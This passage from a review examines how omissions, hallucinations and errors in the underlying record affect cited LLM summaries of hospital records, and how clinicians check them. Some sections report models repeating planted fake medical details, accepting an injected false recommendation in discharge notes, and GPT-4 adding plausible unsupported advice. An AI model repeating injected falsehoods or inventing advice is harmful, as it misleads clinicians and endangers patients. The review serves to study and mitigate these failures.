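| Stays with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR was clearly better, and it cost only $0.03 to $0.13 per summary and took under 20 seconds. The absolute numbers are less certain. The two clinicians disagreed about 70 of the 141 omissions. The review included no decoys, such as facts the summary already covered, so nobody knows how readily the reviewers would have confirmed a false candidate omission. Each candidate also came with a model-written explanation of its context, which may have influenced the reviewers.

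The review measured what proportion of the flagged sentences were real omissions. It didn't measure how many real omissions OmitEHR missed, which would have required reading about 580 sentences per stay. The labels give a rough idea of what it might miss. On average across the test stays, the top 100 sentences included 52% of those labelled as related to the clinician's account. OmitEHR also reads only notes, so it would miss a fever like E07 unless somebody had mentioned it in one.

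### What a conformal guarantee covers

OmitEHR ranks candidates but doesn't limit how many omissions it may miss. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to set such a limit in *CARE*, which shows reviewers likely omissions in the source and likely hallucinations in the summary. It sets its thresholds with conformal methods, which use documents with known errors to limit the average error on new documents.

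The hallucination half is simpler. A model judge gives every summary sentence a score for how well the source supports it, and CARE flags the sentences at or below a threshold λ. It chooses the lowest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of labelled documents, R(λ) is the share of them in which at least one hallucination goes unflagged, and α is the acceptable failure rate. A new document from the same population is no more likely to cause a failure than any of the others. Adding 1/(n + 1) counts the new document as a failure, which is the worst case. With 350 labelled documents and α at 15%, at most 51 may contain an unflagged hallucination.

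CARE shows the reviewer a source sentence as a possible omission only if the judge's scores for its importance and for how likely the summary is to have left it out each meet a threshold. The error for each document is the share of its omissions that CARE doesn't show. CARE starts with thresholds that show the whole source and tries stricter settings in a fixed order. It stops at the first setting where a test can't rule out an average error above 15%, then uses whichever earlier setting shows the fewest sentences.

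CARE misses at most 15% of omissions on average, with 95% confidence. Establishing this takes at least 19 labelled documents, because if the true average error were 15%, the chance of seeing 19 documents in a row without any error would be at most 0.85¹⁹, or 4.6%, just below the permitted 5%.

The guarantee applies to the average document, not to any particular patient, and CARE failed to show at least one omission in 56% to 94% of long documents. The guarantee also requires new documents to resemble the labelled ones, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the system on its own records.

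The labels came from GPT-5, and clinicians may disagree with them. When Bedi and colleagues applied one clinician's labels to 15 summaries of doctor–patient conversations, CARE missed 6.7% of omissions. With another clinician's labels for the same summaries, it missed 21.0%, which is over the limit.

CARE met its targets on average in all five of the tests that used GPT-5's labels, but it often did so by showing the reviewer most of the source:

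| Source | Sentences per document | Labelled as omissions | Shown to the reviewer | Omissions among those shown, as a share of all omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology findings | 8 | 9.3% | 26.4% | 90.4% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 11.4% | 29.3% | 88.7% |
| MIMIC hospital stays | 115 | 48.6% | 62.0% | 89.5% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 43.5% | 72.2% | 92.1% |
| Notes from a private discharge dataset | 359 | 61.0% | 65.7% | 90.9% |

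Bedi and colleagues attribute this burden to scores that don't separate omitted sentences well from the rest. The labels seem to matter at least as much. In the private dataset, the labels imply about 219 omissions per document, although the summaries had only about 36 sentences. No summary of that length could include so much, and any system that must show 85% of 219 omissions will produce a very long list. A stricter definition of an omission might solve this, but a looser target wouldn't.

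CARE's guarantee no longer holds if a hospital calibrates it and then shows only the ten most important sentences, because the extra filter removes omissions that the calibration had counted as shown. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and added the other threshold afterwards, the average share of missed omissions rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the dataset.

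Three clinicians also tried CARE in 75 reviews. They highlighted 50.4% of the labelled omissions without it and 60.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Including omissions that were on CARE's list raises the second figure to 79.0%, but this overstates the benefit because an omission on the list counted even if the clinician ignored it. Reviews took no longer with CARE, and an automatic comparison found similar improvements in the edited summaries with and without it.

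### Abnormal readings that summaries leave out

For structured data, fixed rules can produce the list of required findings. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, did this with data from sensors in the homes of people with dementia. Their program recorded an event whenever a vital sign left its normal range, such as a heart rate below 50 or above 90, and another if it stayed there for at least 30 minutes. They then counted how many of these events appeared in model-written summaries of 100 patient-days:

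| What the model received | Models | Abnormal readings reported | Long-lasting abnormalities reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The raw readings | 4 small open models | 0–2.1% | 0% |
| Averages, extremes and abnormality markers | The same 4 | 18.8–36.7% | 0–60% |
| Charts with the normal ranges drawn in | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% |

The small models left out about two-thirds or more of the abnormal readings, even when the input marked them. Llama-3-8B mentioned 94.2% of the types of measurement but only a third of the abnormal readings, so its summaries often discussed a vital sign without saying it was abnormal. Llama-3-8B's summaries of the raw readings reported no abnormal readings, yet another model had rated them 4 out of 5 for clarity, which tied for the highest score in the study.

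Shukla and colleagues credit the charts for the best result, but they tested charts only with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the other four. The 100% is also weak evidence, because every score in that column is a multiple of 20%, which suggests there may have been only five such events. The matching rule also required a summary to name the vital sign and call it abnormal, so one that gave a high reading without comment may have earned no credit.

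### Facts that the supplied data never contained

Researchers often measure omissions by comparing a model's summary with a doctor's. This penalises the model for leaving out facts it never received. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured how many such facts there are. They used a model to split the doctors' discharge summaries for 200 MIMIC-III admissions into 33,522 facts and search the patient's earlier notes for each one. It found support for only 6,301 (18.8%).

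The other 81.2% may still be correct. A doctor may have decided on a drug change or follow-up appointment at discharge, learned something from the patient, or drawn a conclusion from several notes. The method probably undercounts support. It searched only notes, so a laboratory value that appeared only in the tables would look unsupported. It also split long sets of notes into chunks and required one chunk to support the whole fact.

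Two older open models wrote summaries from the same notes. The score depends greatly on which of the doctors' facts they should have included:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Med42-v2 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported facts omitted, out of 6,301 | 4,210 | 3,601 |
| Recall of supported facts | 33% | 43% |
| Recall of all the doctors' facts | 8% | 10% |

Recall of supported facts is the fairer measure, and it is still low, partly because the models' summaries were shorter. They averaged 52 and 60 facts, compared with 168 in the doctors' summaries. The models also chose different facts, including 3,574 and 4,829 supported ones that were absent from the doctors' summaries. Some of these may have been useful.

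A model that follows the supplied-data rule perfectly would correctly leave out most of what these doctors wrote. A discharge template should therefore have marked blanks for the follow-up plan, drug changes and anything else that a doctor decides at the end of the stay. Without the blanks, a reader may mistake a well-cited draft for a complete one, or a model may fill the gap with plausible advice, as GPT-4 did in emergency summaries.

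### Correct citations to wrong entries

A grounded claim repeats any mistake in its source. Suppose the invented patient's record also contained these sentences from notes:

| ID | Date | Sentence | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N1.4 | 10 January | Takes ibuprofen daily for back pain | The patient stopped in February |
| N2.6 | 3 March | Possible pneumonia | A chest X-ray on 4 March was clear |
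| N3.6 | 5 March | Possible pneumonia | A doctor copied the line from N2.6 |
| N4.2 | 5 March | Left kidney removed in 2019 | A doctor typed it into the wrong patient's record |

"The patient takes ibuprofen daily (N1.4)" would pass a reference check and probably a support check, although the entry is out of date. Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, so the error would give the doctor a false explanation for the creatinine. "Pneumonia is possible (N2.6, N3.6)" looks like the opinion of two doctors on two days, but it is one opinion that somebody copied after the X-ray. The claim about the kidney is false even though it is cited correctly.

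#### Planted errors

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested six language models on 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented medical detail (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*). HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives as examples a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases.

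A one-line warning that some information might be inaccurate reduced the average error rate from 66% to 44%, according to eMarketer's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, one of the researchers says the warning cut errors "nearly in half", but these figures show a reduction of one-third.

A citation rule can stop a model from adding unsupported explanations to a false entry in the record, but not from repeating the entry. If that entry were a raised "serum neurostatin", a summary that reported the result would be grounded. An added explanation that the result indicates nerve damage would have no event to cite, so a support check should reject it.

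In a second, more realistic experiment from 2026, the team added one false recommendation to real discharge summaries from the MIMIC database. One example, from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Models accepted false statements more often in discharge notes than in social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Mount Sinai reports that the study tested nine models with more than a million prompts, whereas HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts.

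The result matters for grounded summaries because the supplied data are almost entirely in clinical language, which the models in this experiment were more likely to accept as true. A summary can limit the harm by attributing a claim to its source. For example, "The discharge note of 3 March advised cold milk (N5.2)" lets the reader judge the advice, whereas "The patient should drink cold milk (N5.2)" repeats the note's mistake as the summary's own advice.

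#### Errors from model-written notes

Models increasingly write notes that other models later read. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested whether an unfounded diagnosis survives this process. For each of 300 MIMIC-III patients, they had one model rewrite a passage in a single note. In one version, the model also added a diagnosis absent from the record, worded as a possibility not yet ruled out. A second model then summarised the record with and without the added diagnosis.

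The main summarising model, Gemma-4-26B, repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. For five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% in the first case and from 2.5% to 23.9% in the second. When a different model wrote the additions, Gemma-4-26B's rates fell to 10.2% and 8.3%, probably because those additions were shorter.

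The summarising models mostly followed their instructions to write only from the notes and to keep expressions of doubt, and almost every diagnosis that carried over was still worded as a possibility. A support check would have accepted these claims. The two models with the most accurate summaries of the original records also passed on the most false diagnoses, perhaps because a model that reads the notes more thoroughly also picks up more of their errors. The summaries' overall quality scores barely changed.

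A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and found that only 14 of the additions were unfounded, because some of the others were reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 had carried over, and the clinician thought five of these would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The team had deliberately chosen a sample in which half the additions carried over, so these figures aren't evidence of a 50% rate.

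Liu and colleagues also inserted model-written summaries that had no planted error. When these made up half of the record, accuracy ratings for the final summary were 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the same amount of text was copied from earlier notes. Rewording the copied text with a model did no measurable harm, so the drop came from the content of the inserted summaries rather than their style. The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model.

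The experiment doesn't show that copying notes is safe. The copied passages weren't chosen for being wrong, whereas the danger in a real record is that someone copies a diagnosis after a test has ruled it out. The records also predate language models, and the experiment covered only one round of writing and reading. Errors could build up over several rounds, since each summary becomes another document that the next model can cite.

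### Partial remedies

Event citations make one kind of omission easy to catch. A hospital can define required findings for each type of document, such as every temperature of 38 °C or more, the highest and latest creatinine, and each antibiotic given. Software then finds the matching events and compares their IDs with the ones that the model cited:

```
Required events:  E01 E02 E04 E06 E07
Cited events:     E01 E02 E04 E06
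Not cited:        E07
```

The software can return E07 to the model to include or show it to the doctor. This takes almost no computation, and it would have caught the missing fever in the summary at the start of this section. The new sentence still needs a support check, and the list covers only findings that somebody thought to include. A detector such as OmitEHR is more suitable for symptoms and plans in notes, but it should show only a few candidate omissions so that doctors will read them.

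Conflict and recency checks address errors in the record. For each claim about a current drug or diagnosis, software can search for later entries on the same subject and show any that disagree. For example, it would show the clear X-ray of 4 March beside the copied line about pneumonia. It can also require the claim to include a date, as in "On 10 January, the patient was taking ibuprofen daily (N1.4)", which stays true even though the patient later stopped taking it.

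The software shouldn't automatically prefer the newest entry. If the laboratory mislabelled the tube for E04, the latest creatinine is the wrong one. The model also shouldn't correct an entry that looks wrong, because an unusual dose may be deliberate. It should report the entry and flag the conflict for a clinician. These checks can't help when the record contains only one version of a fact, as with the missing kidney.

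Copied text needs separate treatment. Software can compare sentences across notes, keep the date of the first appearance, and count identical copies as one source. This would also shorten lists of omissions. In the private discharge dataset, about 19% of the sentences CARE showed to reviewers repeated content it had already shown.

Every entry should also record who or what wrote it:

```
{ "id": "N3.6",
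  "text": "Possible pneumonia",
  "written_by": "model draft",
  "signed_by": "Dr A",
  "first_written": "3 March",
  "copied_from": "N2.6" }
```

A hospital can then leave earlier model-written summaries out of the supplied data, or require any claim based on one to cite the original entries as well. The label has to stay on the text after a doctor signs it. A doctor who signs a draft takes responsibility for it but may not have checked every line, and once the software files it as an ordinary doctor's note, a later model cannot distinguish a person's observations from text that a model supplied.

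## Cited summaries in hospital use and how clinicians check them

A citation helps clinicians only if they open it and notice when the source doesn't support the claim. Thousands of clinicians now use tools that summarise patient records, and some of these tools cite a source for each claim. In a randomised trial at Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, clinicians with such a tool finished their tasks in 37.6% less time, and blinded physicians scored their work as no less accurate.

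There is much less evidence about how clinicians check the citations. No published study of a hospital tool appears to report how often clinicians open them. One trial counted the errors left in discharge documents after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians removed most of the invented additions but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

### Scout's trial at Duke

Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, describe Scout, a search and summary tool that Duke built for its own staff. A clinician types a request about one patient, and a language model plans the search and calls other models to fetch notes, laboratory results and other data. Each retrieval passes the unique ID of the data it used to the final answer. When the clinician selects a citation, Scout opens an "evidence card" with the original value or the relevant passage of the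 note.

Gao and colleagues' list of data types includes drug orders but not doses given. For the invented patient, Scout could have found the vancomycin order (E05), but could have found the dose (E06) only if someone had mentioned it in a note.

For the trial, seven senior physicians each wrote a task for their own specialty and chose ten patients whose charts they knew. The task for kidney clinics, for example, was to determine how creatinine had changed since the last visit and whether the patient had started any drugs that harm the kidneys. Twenty participants, including doctors, nurses and transplant coordinators, each completed five cases with Scout and five with the EHR alone, and the order of the two sets was random.

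Participants timed themselves and stopped the timer when they would have been comfortable letting someone act on their work. The physician who had written the task then scored the work without knowing which tool the participant had used.

| Measure | EHR alone | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes | 37.6% less (31.1% to 43.5%) |
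| Workload, 0–100 | 32.8 | 24.1 | −8.7 (−12.0 to −5.5) |
| Accuracy, 0–10 | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Completeness, 0–10 | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Relevance, 0–10 | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

Gao and colleagues decided in advance that Scout would count as no worse on quality if the lower end of each interval stayed above −0.5, and all three did. The time saving is large and includes the time spent writing requests and waiting for answers.

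The trial compared Scout with the EHR alone, so it can't show what the citations contributed. A version of Scout without citations might have been as fast, or faster if its users had checked less. The quality scores also measure the combined work of a person and a tool. And an average score can hide rare, serious errors. Each tool was used for only 100 pieces of work, and an error that occurs in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100.

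Participants rated their own performance 4.8 points lower on a 100-point scale with Scout, although the physicians scored the work no lower. Gao and colleagues suggest that people are more confident about facts they have found themselves. A little doubt may be useful because it gives readers a reason to open the citations.

### The audit of 187 claims

Gao and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to check Scout's own outputs for the 70 patients. They call a claim a hallucination if nothing in the chart supports it and an inaccuracy if the chart contradicts it. GPT-4.1 found 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, reported as 0.38 and 0.34 per output. It found neither in 47 of the 70 outputs.

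The judge first compared each group of statements with the passages that Scout had cited. If anything seemed unsupported, it checked again using the full text of the relevant documents. The published rates include this second check, so they measure how often the chart supports the claims, and a claim with a bad citation could still pass. Gao and colleagues don't separately report the results of the first check, which would have shown how often the cited passages were enough.

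The team then checked every claim in five outputs by hand:

| Result | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| Accepted by the judge and supported by the chart | 170 |
| Flagged by the judge but supported by the chart | 11 |
| Flagged, true, but without a proper citation | 2 |
| Flagged, and outdated or misclassified | 4 |

Eleven of the 17 flags were therefore wrong. A high share of false flags is common when real errors are rare. In one case, the judge wrote that a patient's gum disease could not be verified and then, in the same explanation, that the problem lists confirmed it. The two true claims without proper citations are a different kind of fault, since Scout is supposed to cite a source for every claim.

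The other four claims were real errors, about 2% of the total. Some relied on old information that a newer note contradicted, and others put symptoms in the wrong category of a list. An evidence card does little to expose an outdated claim, because it shows a real note that supports the claim, such as N1.4 on the invented patient's ibuprofen.

The sample was small and probably unusual, since its five outputs were 7% of the total but received 17 of the judge's 51 flags. The researchers found no errors in the 170 claims the judge accepted, but with a sample of that size, the error rate among such claims could still be as high as about 1.8%. The researchers who did the audit had also built Scout.

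#### "No fabricated content"

A later paper from the same institute makes the audit sound more reassuring. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that the review of 187 claims "found no fabricated content". Gao and colleagues originally reported only that every claim had some related content in the chart, and they added that the supporting text was sometimes outdated, miscategorised or insufficiently cited.

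Having related content in the chart is a much lower standard than having support from it. Even the invented second dose of vancomycin would meet the lower standard, because the chart contains the order and the first dose. Hospital staff who read only the later paper might conclude that the audit found no errors, when it found four in five outputs.

### From 20 participants to 2,635 users

Duke's hospital system gave the first users outside the trial access to Scout in September 2025. On 9 July 2026, it opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, mostly those of doctors and other clinicians who can prescribe. Account holders first had to take a course of about 11 minutes. By 6 August, 2,635 people had used Scout for 80,465 tasks on the records of 37,002 patients. About 40% of the tasks were summaries, and half of all answers arrived within 40 seconds.

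These figures show demand. Yeh and colleagues say they did not measure accuracy again during the rollout, but they describe two defects found in testing, both relevant to any system that depends on citations.

In the first, one of the models that fetch evidence could fail partway through its search. Scout checked for evidence only once, after that model's turn had ended, so it could in principle write an answer without any evidence. The developers moved the check to just before Scout writes the answer. They also added two tests that run before each new version goes live. These tests confirm that Scout has some evidence, which is necessary for a grounded answer but far from sufficient.

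Clinicians found the second defect while testing a prompt for discharge summaries that was not yet in clinical use. The model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. A citation would have led to the right passage, but the reader would still have had to redo the sum. The developers told the model to copy drug information word for word and banned dose calculations, first in that prompt and later in all of Scout.

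Few prompts receive that much testing. Users had saved 752 prompts for reuse, but only two had completed the hospital system's approval process, which includes continued automatic fact-checking. Users can run a personal prompt without further evidence but are expected to validate each output, so for most tasks the main protection against an error is the person who reads the answer.

### ChatEHR and the comparison with Scout

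*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a similar tool at Stanford. ChatEHR loads all or a chosen part of a patient's record into the model's input and lets the clinician ask questions in a chat window. Its instructions include a version of the supplied-data rule and tell the model to explain when the notes don't contain the answer.

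ChatEHR had no automatic citations when Shah and colleagues measured its error rates in late 2025. They say that citations linking each fact to its place in the record are planned, and that some users had expected them from the start.

A model judge found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary in a set of 719. Half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim. Shah and colleagues reviewed the errors in an earlier sample from the pilot and found that most involved the order of events, confused numbers, an action credited to the wrong person, or a wrong guess at the overall plan of care.

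It is tempting to credit Scout's citations for its lower rates, since both teams used the same prompts for their judges. Almost everything else differed:

| | Scout | ChatEHR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic citations | Yes | Planned |
| Hallucinations per output | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per output | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| Outputs judged | 70 answers to tasks that physicians had written | 719 summaries from everyday use |
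| Model judge | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Evidence given to the judge | Cited passages, then full documents | Up to 200 short passages found by a search |

The choice of judge could explain much of the gap. In Scout's audit, about two-thirds of GPT-4.1's flags were wrong. If the same share of flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatEHR's judge, were wrong, ChatEHR's 2.33 unsupported claims per summary would fall to about 0.8, but nobody has published such an audit for ChatEHR. Its judge was also given 500-character fragments, so it may have missed support that would have been obvious in the full document.

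The tasks differed too. Scout's tasks came with a detailed template, whereas ChatEHR's users could ask for anything in their own words. The outputs may also have differed in length, and a rate per output doesn't adjust for that. Scout also searches the record in several steps, while ChatEHR loads it all at once, so even a comparison on the same patients with the same judge wouldn't isolate the effect of citations. To do that, one of the hospitals would have to run its own tool with and without them.

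### Whether clinicians open the citations

Shah and colleagues warn that clinicians may check less as they get used to a tool, and recommend tracking how often users view the source documents. In a system like Scout, selecting a citation opens a card, so these views should be easy to count. Yeh and colleagues' results don't include this count, but their logs store each answer with its citations, and recording clicks would be a small addition.

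The timings from Scout's trial suggest that most participants checked only some of the claims, unless the audited outputs were much longer than the rest. The five audited outputs averaged 37 claims. At ten seconds per claim, checking them all would have taken about six minutes, which was the average total time per case with Scout. That time also included writing the request, waiting for the answer and editing it.

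Checking some of the claims can be reasonable, since a doctor may verify the creatinine and skip the patient's height. Its value depends on two separate quantities:

share of errors caught = share of wrong claims that the reader checks × share of those errors that the reader recognises

If a doctor opens the citations for 8 of 40 claims, chosen without any hint about which are wrong, and recognises 80% of the errors among them, the doctor catches 16% of all the errors on average (0.2 × 0.8). If a checker flags 90% of the wrong claims and the doctor opens the citations for every flagged claim, the share rises to 72% (0.9 × 0.8), though some flags will be false alarms. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a hospital should care about which citations doctors open as well as how many. Click logs would record which citations doctors opened, but not whether they recognised the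 errors.

*Traceable Text* (2024) tested summaries of medical records in which each phrase linked to its source passage. It reports that the links helped people answer questions about the records, and improved accuracy markedly when the summary contained a hallucination. In a final task, participants read their own medical notes, and 95% said they could see themselves using such links to do so.

This is good evidence that people can use links to find errors when they have a reason to look. The participants were reading as patients and had questions to answer. A doctor with a full ward has less time and isn't given questions that prompt them to check each sentence.

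The design of the link may also matter. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman argue that the effort needed to verify summaries still hinders trust, and they tested an interface in which a reader clicks a sentence to inspect its source. Two of the three work for a company that sells record summaries. Their reasoning is plausible, because a reader who follows a link to a ten-page note must still find the relevant passage, while Scout's cards show only that passage.

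Cited drafts don't necessarily save physicians time. Stanford's MedAgentBrief wrote hospital summaries overnight and linked each statement to its source note. In a ten-week pilot, five of seven physicians with timing data cut their median documentation time by up to 2.9 minutes, but the savings were not statistically significant, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Physicians reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. Their reports don't include any errors they missed.

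### Errors that clinicians leave in drafts

To count missed errors, researchers have to compare the model's draft with the version the clinician signed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports an October 2026 trial that did this at a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that staff either assembled from standard templates or drafted with an open model on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of which had model-written drafts.

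| Error in the draft | Total | Fixed by clinicians | Left in the document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 |

The numbers are small, but the difference between 82% and 27% is unlikely to be due to chance. A clinician who has just examined a child will probably notice a symptom that nobody mentioned. A wrong expansion is easier to miss because it replaces something that was in the notes.

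A citation would not help much with the second kind. "MS" in a note can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. If the model chooses the wrong one and cites the note, a reader who opens the citation will find "MS" and have to work out from the rest of the note which condition the note's writer meant. A safer design would keep the abbreviation as written, or expand it only when the hospital's abbreviation list gives it a single meaning.

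Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 model-written drafts, yet 20 of the 44 errors remained, so clinicians may edit a draft without checking it thoroughly. The reviewers rated none of the remaining discrepancies in the physicians' records as seriously consequential, but with only 58 drafts, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%.

#### Fewer edits and more errors

A study at NYU Langone Health in New York shows how edit counts can mislead. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared a physician's summary with a model's draft for each of 100 hospital stays. Ten junior doctors edited both versions without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary.

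They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Small and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's drafts were closer to the quality standard they had set. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs, giving 200 judgments. They found the model-drafted versions more complete, but more prone to false or invented statements:

| Which edited version had fewer false statements | Judgments |
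| --- | --- |
| No difference | 129 |
| The physician's | 52 |
| The model's | 19 |

In 43 of the 52 judgments that favoured the physician's version, the difference was slight. The senior physicians attributed many of the model's errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The records of a whole stay would not fit into the input of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the software had used these models to write summaries of summaries, and this repeated summarizing often scrambled the chronology. Newer models don't need that workaround.

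The study doesn't show how many errors the junior doctors missed, because nobody rated the drafts before editing. The doctors may have removed most of the false statements, or hardly noticed any. In *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review), lead author William Small warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust polished machine output. But the doctors didn't know which texts came from a model, so unless they could guess, trust in the machine itself is an unlikely explanation for missed errors. Fluent prose and three minutes of editing would be enough to explain them.

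The drafts in the study had no citations. NYU Langone has since linked every fact to the note it came from, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that the health system planned a randomised trial of the tool's effect on note quality and charting time. The links should help clinicians catch invented facts, but they will help less with events in the wrong order, because each event may have a correct source even when the sentence connects them incorrectly.

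Editing can also remove information that belongs in the text. In a South Korean study, six emergency physicians edited model-written discharge notes for 50 patients. The edited notes scored better than notes the physicians had written themselves, but lower on completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5), according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. The loss is small, but it means that human review does not always improve a draft in every respect.

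#### Trust in a tool with frequent flags

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated a summary tool built into the EHR at Mount Sinai's seven hospitals. The tool comes from Epic, which also makes the EHR software at Duke and NYU Langone. According to Yesil Science's account of the results, *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

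The headline counts every flag as a fabrication, but some flags may be wrong. In a test on five summaries, the detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of units. If all of its mistakes were false flags, the true rate would be nearer 9%, and if they were all missed errors, it would be nearer 15%. Five summaries are too few to say which is closer. Both rates are well above the 2% of real errors in Scout's audit, though the two teams divided and judged the text differently.

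In the same evaluation, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed said they were comfortable relying on the summaries with little verification. Yesil Science presents this as a sign of distrust because it is less than half. Given the detector's results, it seems more worrying that so many would check so little. A clinician who reads seven doubtful statements in every summary and verifies few of them will probably act on one eventually.

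The tool also read only 5.8% of the available notes on average. Many notes in a long stay repeat each other, so a low share isn't a problem in itself, but a clinician can't tell from the summary whether the tool read the important note. When clinicians regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one only 37.9% of the time, so two doctors on the same ward could read different accounts of one patient on the same day. A hospital should at least store the version each doctor saw, with its sources, so that someone can later reconstruct what the doctor knew.

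### What the US regulator expects

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient. In guidance on this condition, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers describe the software's methods and data in plain language, show the relevant patient information, and point out anything missing or unexpected in it.

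Event citations can show the patient information behind a recommendation, but they don't explain the medical reasoning. "Stop vancomycin (E04, E06)" would still need the rule or guideline that connects a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL to that advice. The condition concerns recommendations, so it may matter less for a tool like Scout, which Duke designed to report what is in the record without diagnosing or recommending treatment.

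The law's test is whether a clinician can review the basis for a tool's output, so a tool could pass even if nobody opens its links. Hospitals that want to know whether the review works in practice have to measure it themselves.

### Measuring the human check

A hospital can use data it already has, comparing a sample of drafts with the signed versions, as the researchers in the children's emergency department did, and counting the remaining errors by type. If wrong abbreviations get through and invented symptoms don't, the developers know to prevent wrong abbreviations in software. The comparison needs a careful reader with plenty of time, because a hurried reviewer would miss the same errors as the first doctor.

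Click logs are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A doctor who never opens a citation may be careless, or may know the patient well enough to recognise each statement. Logs are most informative for claims that a checker has flagged. If doctors sign drafts without opening the flagged citations, the flags are not prompting them to check, and the hospital should either reduce the number of incorrect flags or require doctors to respond to each flag before signing.

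The most direct way to test whether clinicians catch errors in cited summaries is to plant some. Staff change a few details in well-cited drafts based on old records or invented patients, such as replacing a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL with the previous day's 1.1 and citing E03. They then ask clinicians to review the drafts under normal time pressure and count how many changes they find. Giving half of the clinicians drafts without citations would show how much the citations help. With 50 planted errors and a catch rate near one-half, the measured rate would be accurate to about 14 percentage points either way, enough to tell a reliable check from a poor one. The altered drafts must stay in a test system, where no later doctor or model can use them as a patient's history.
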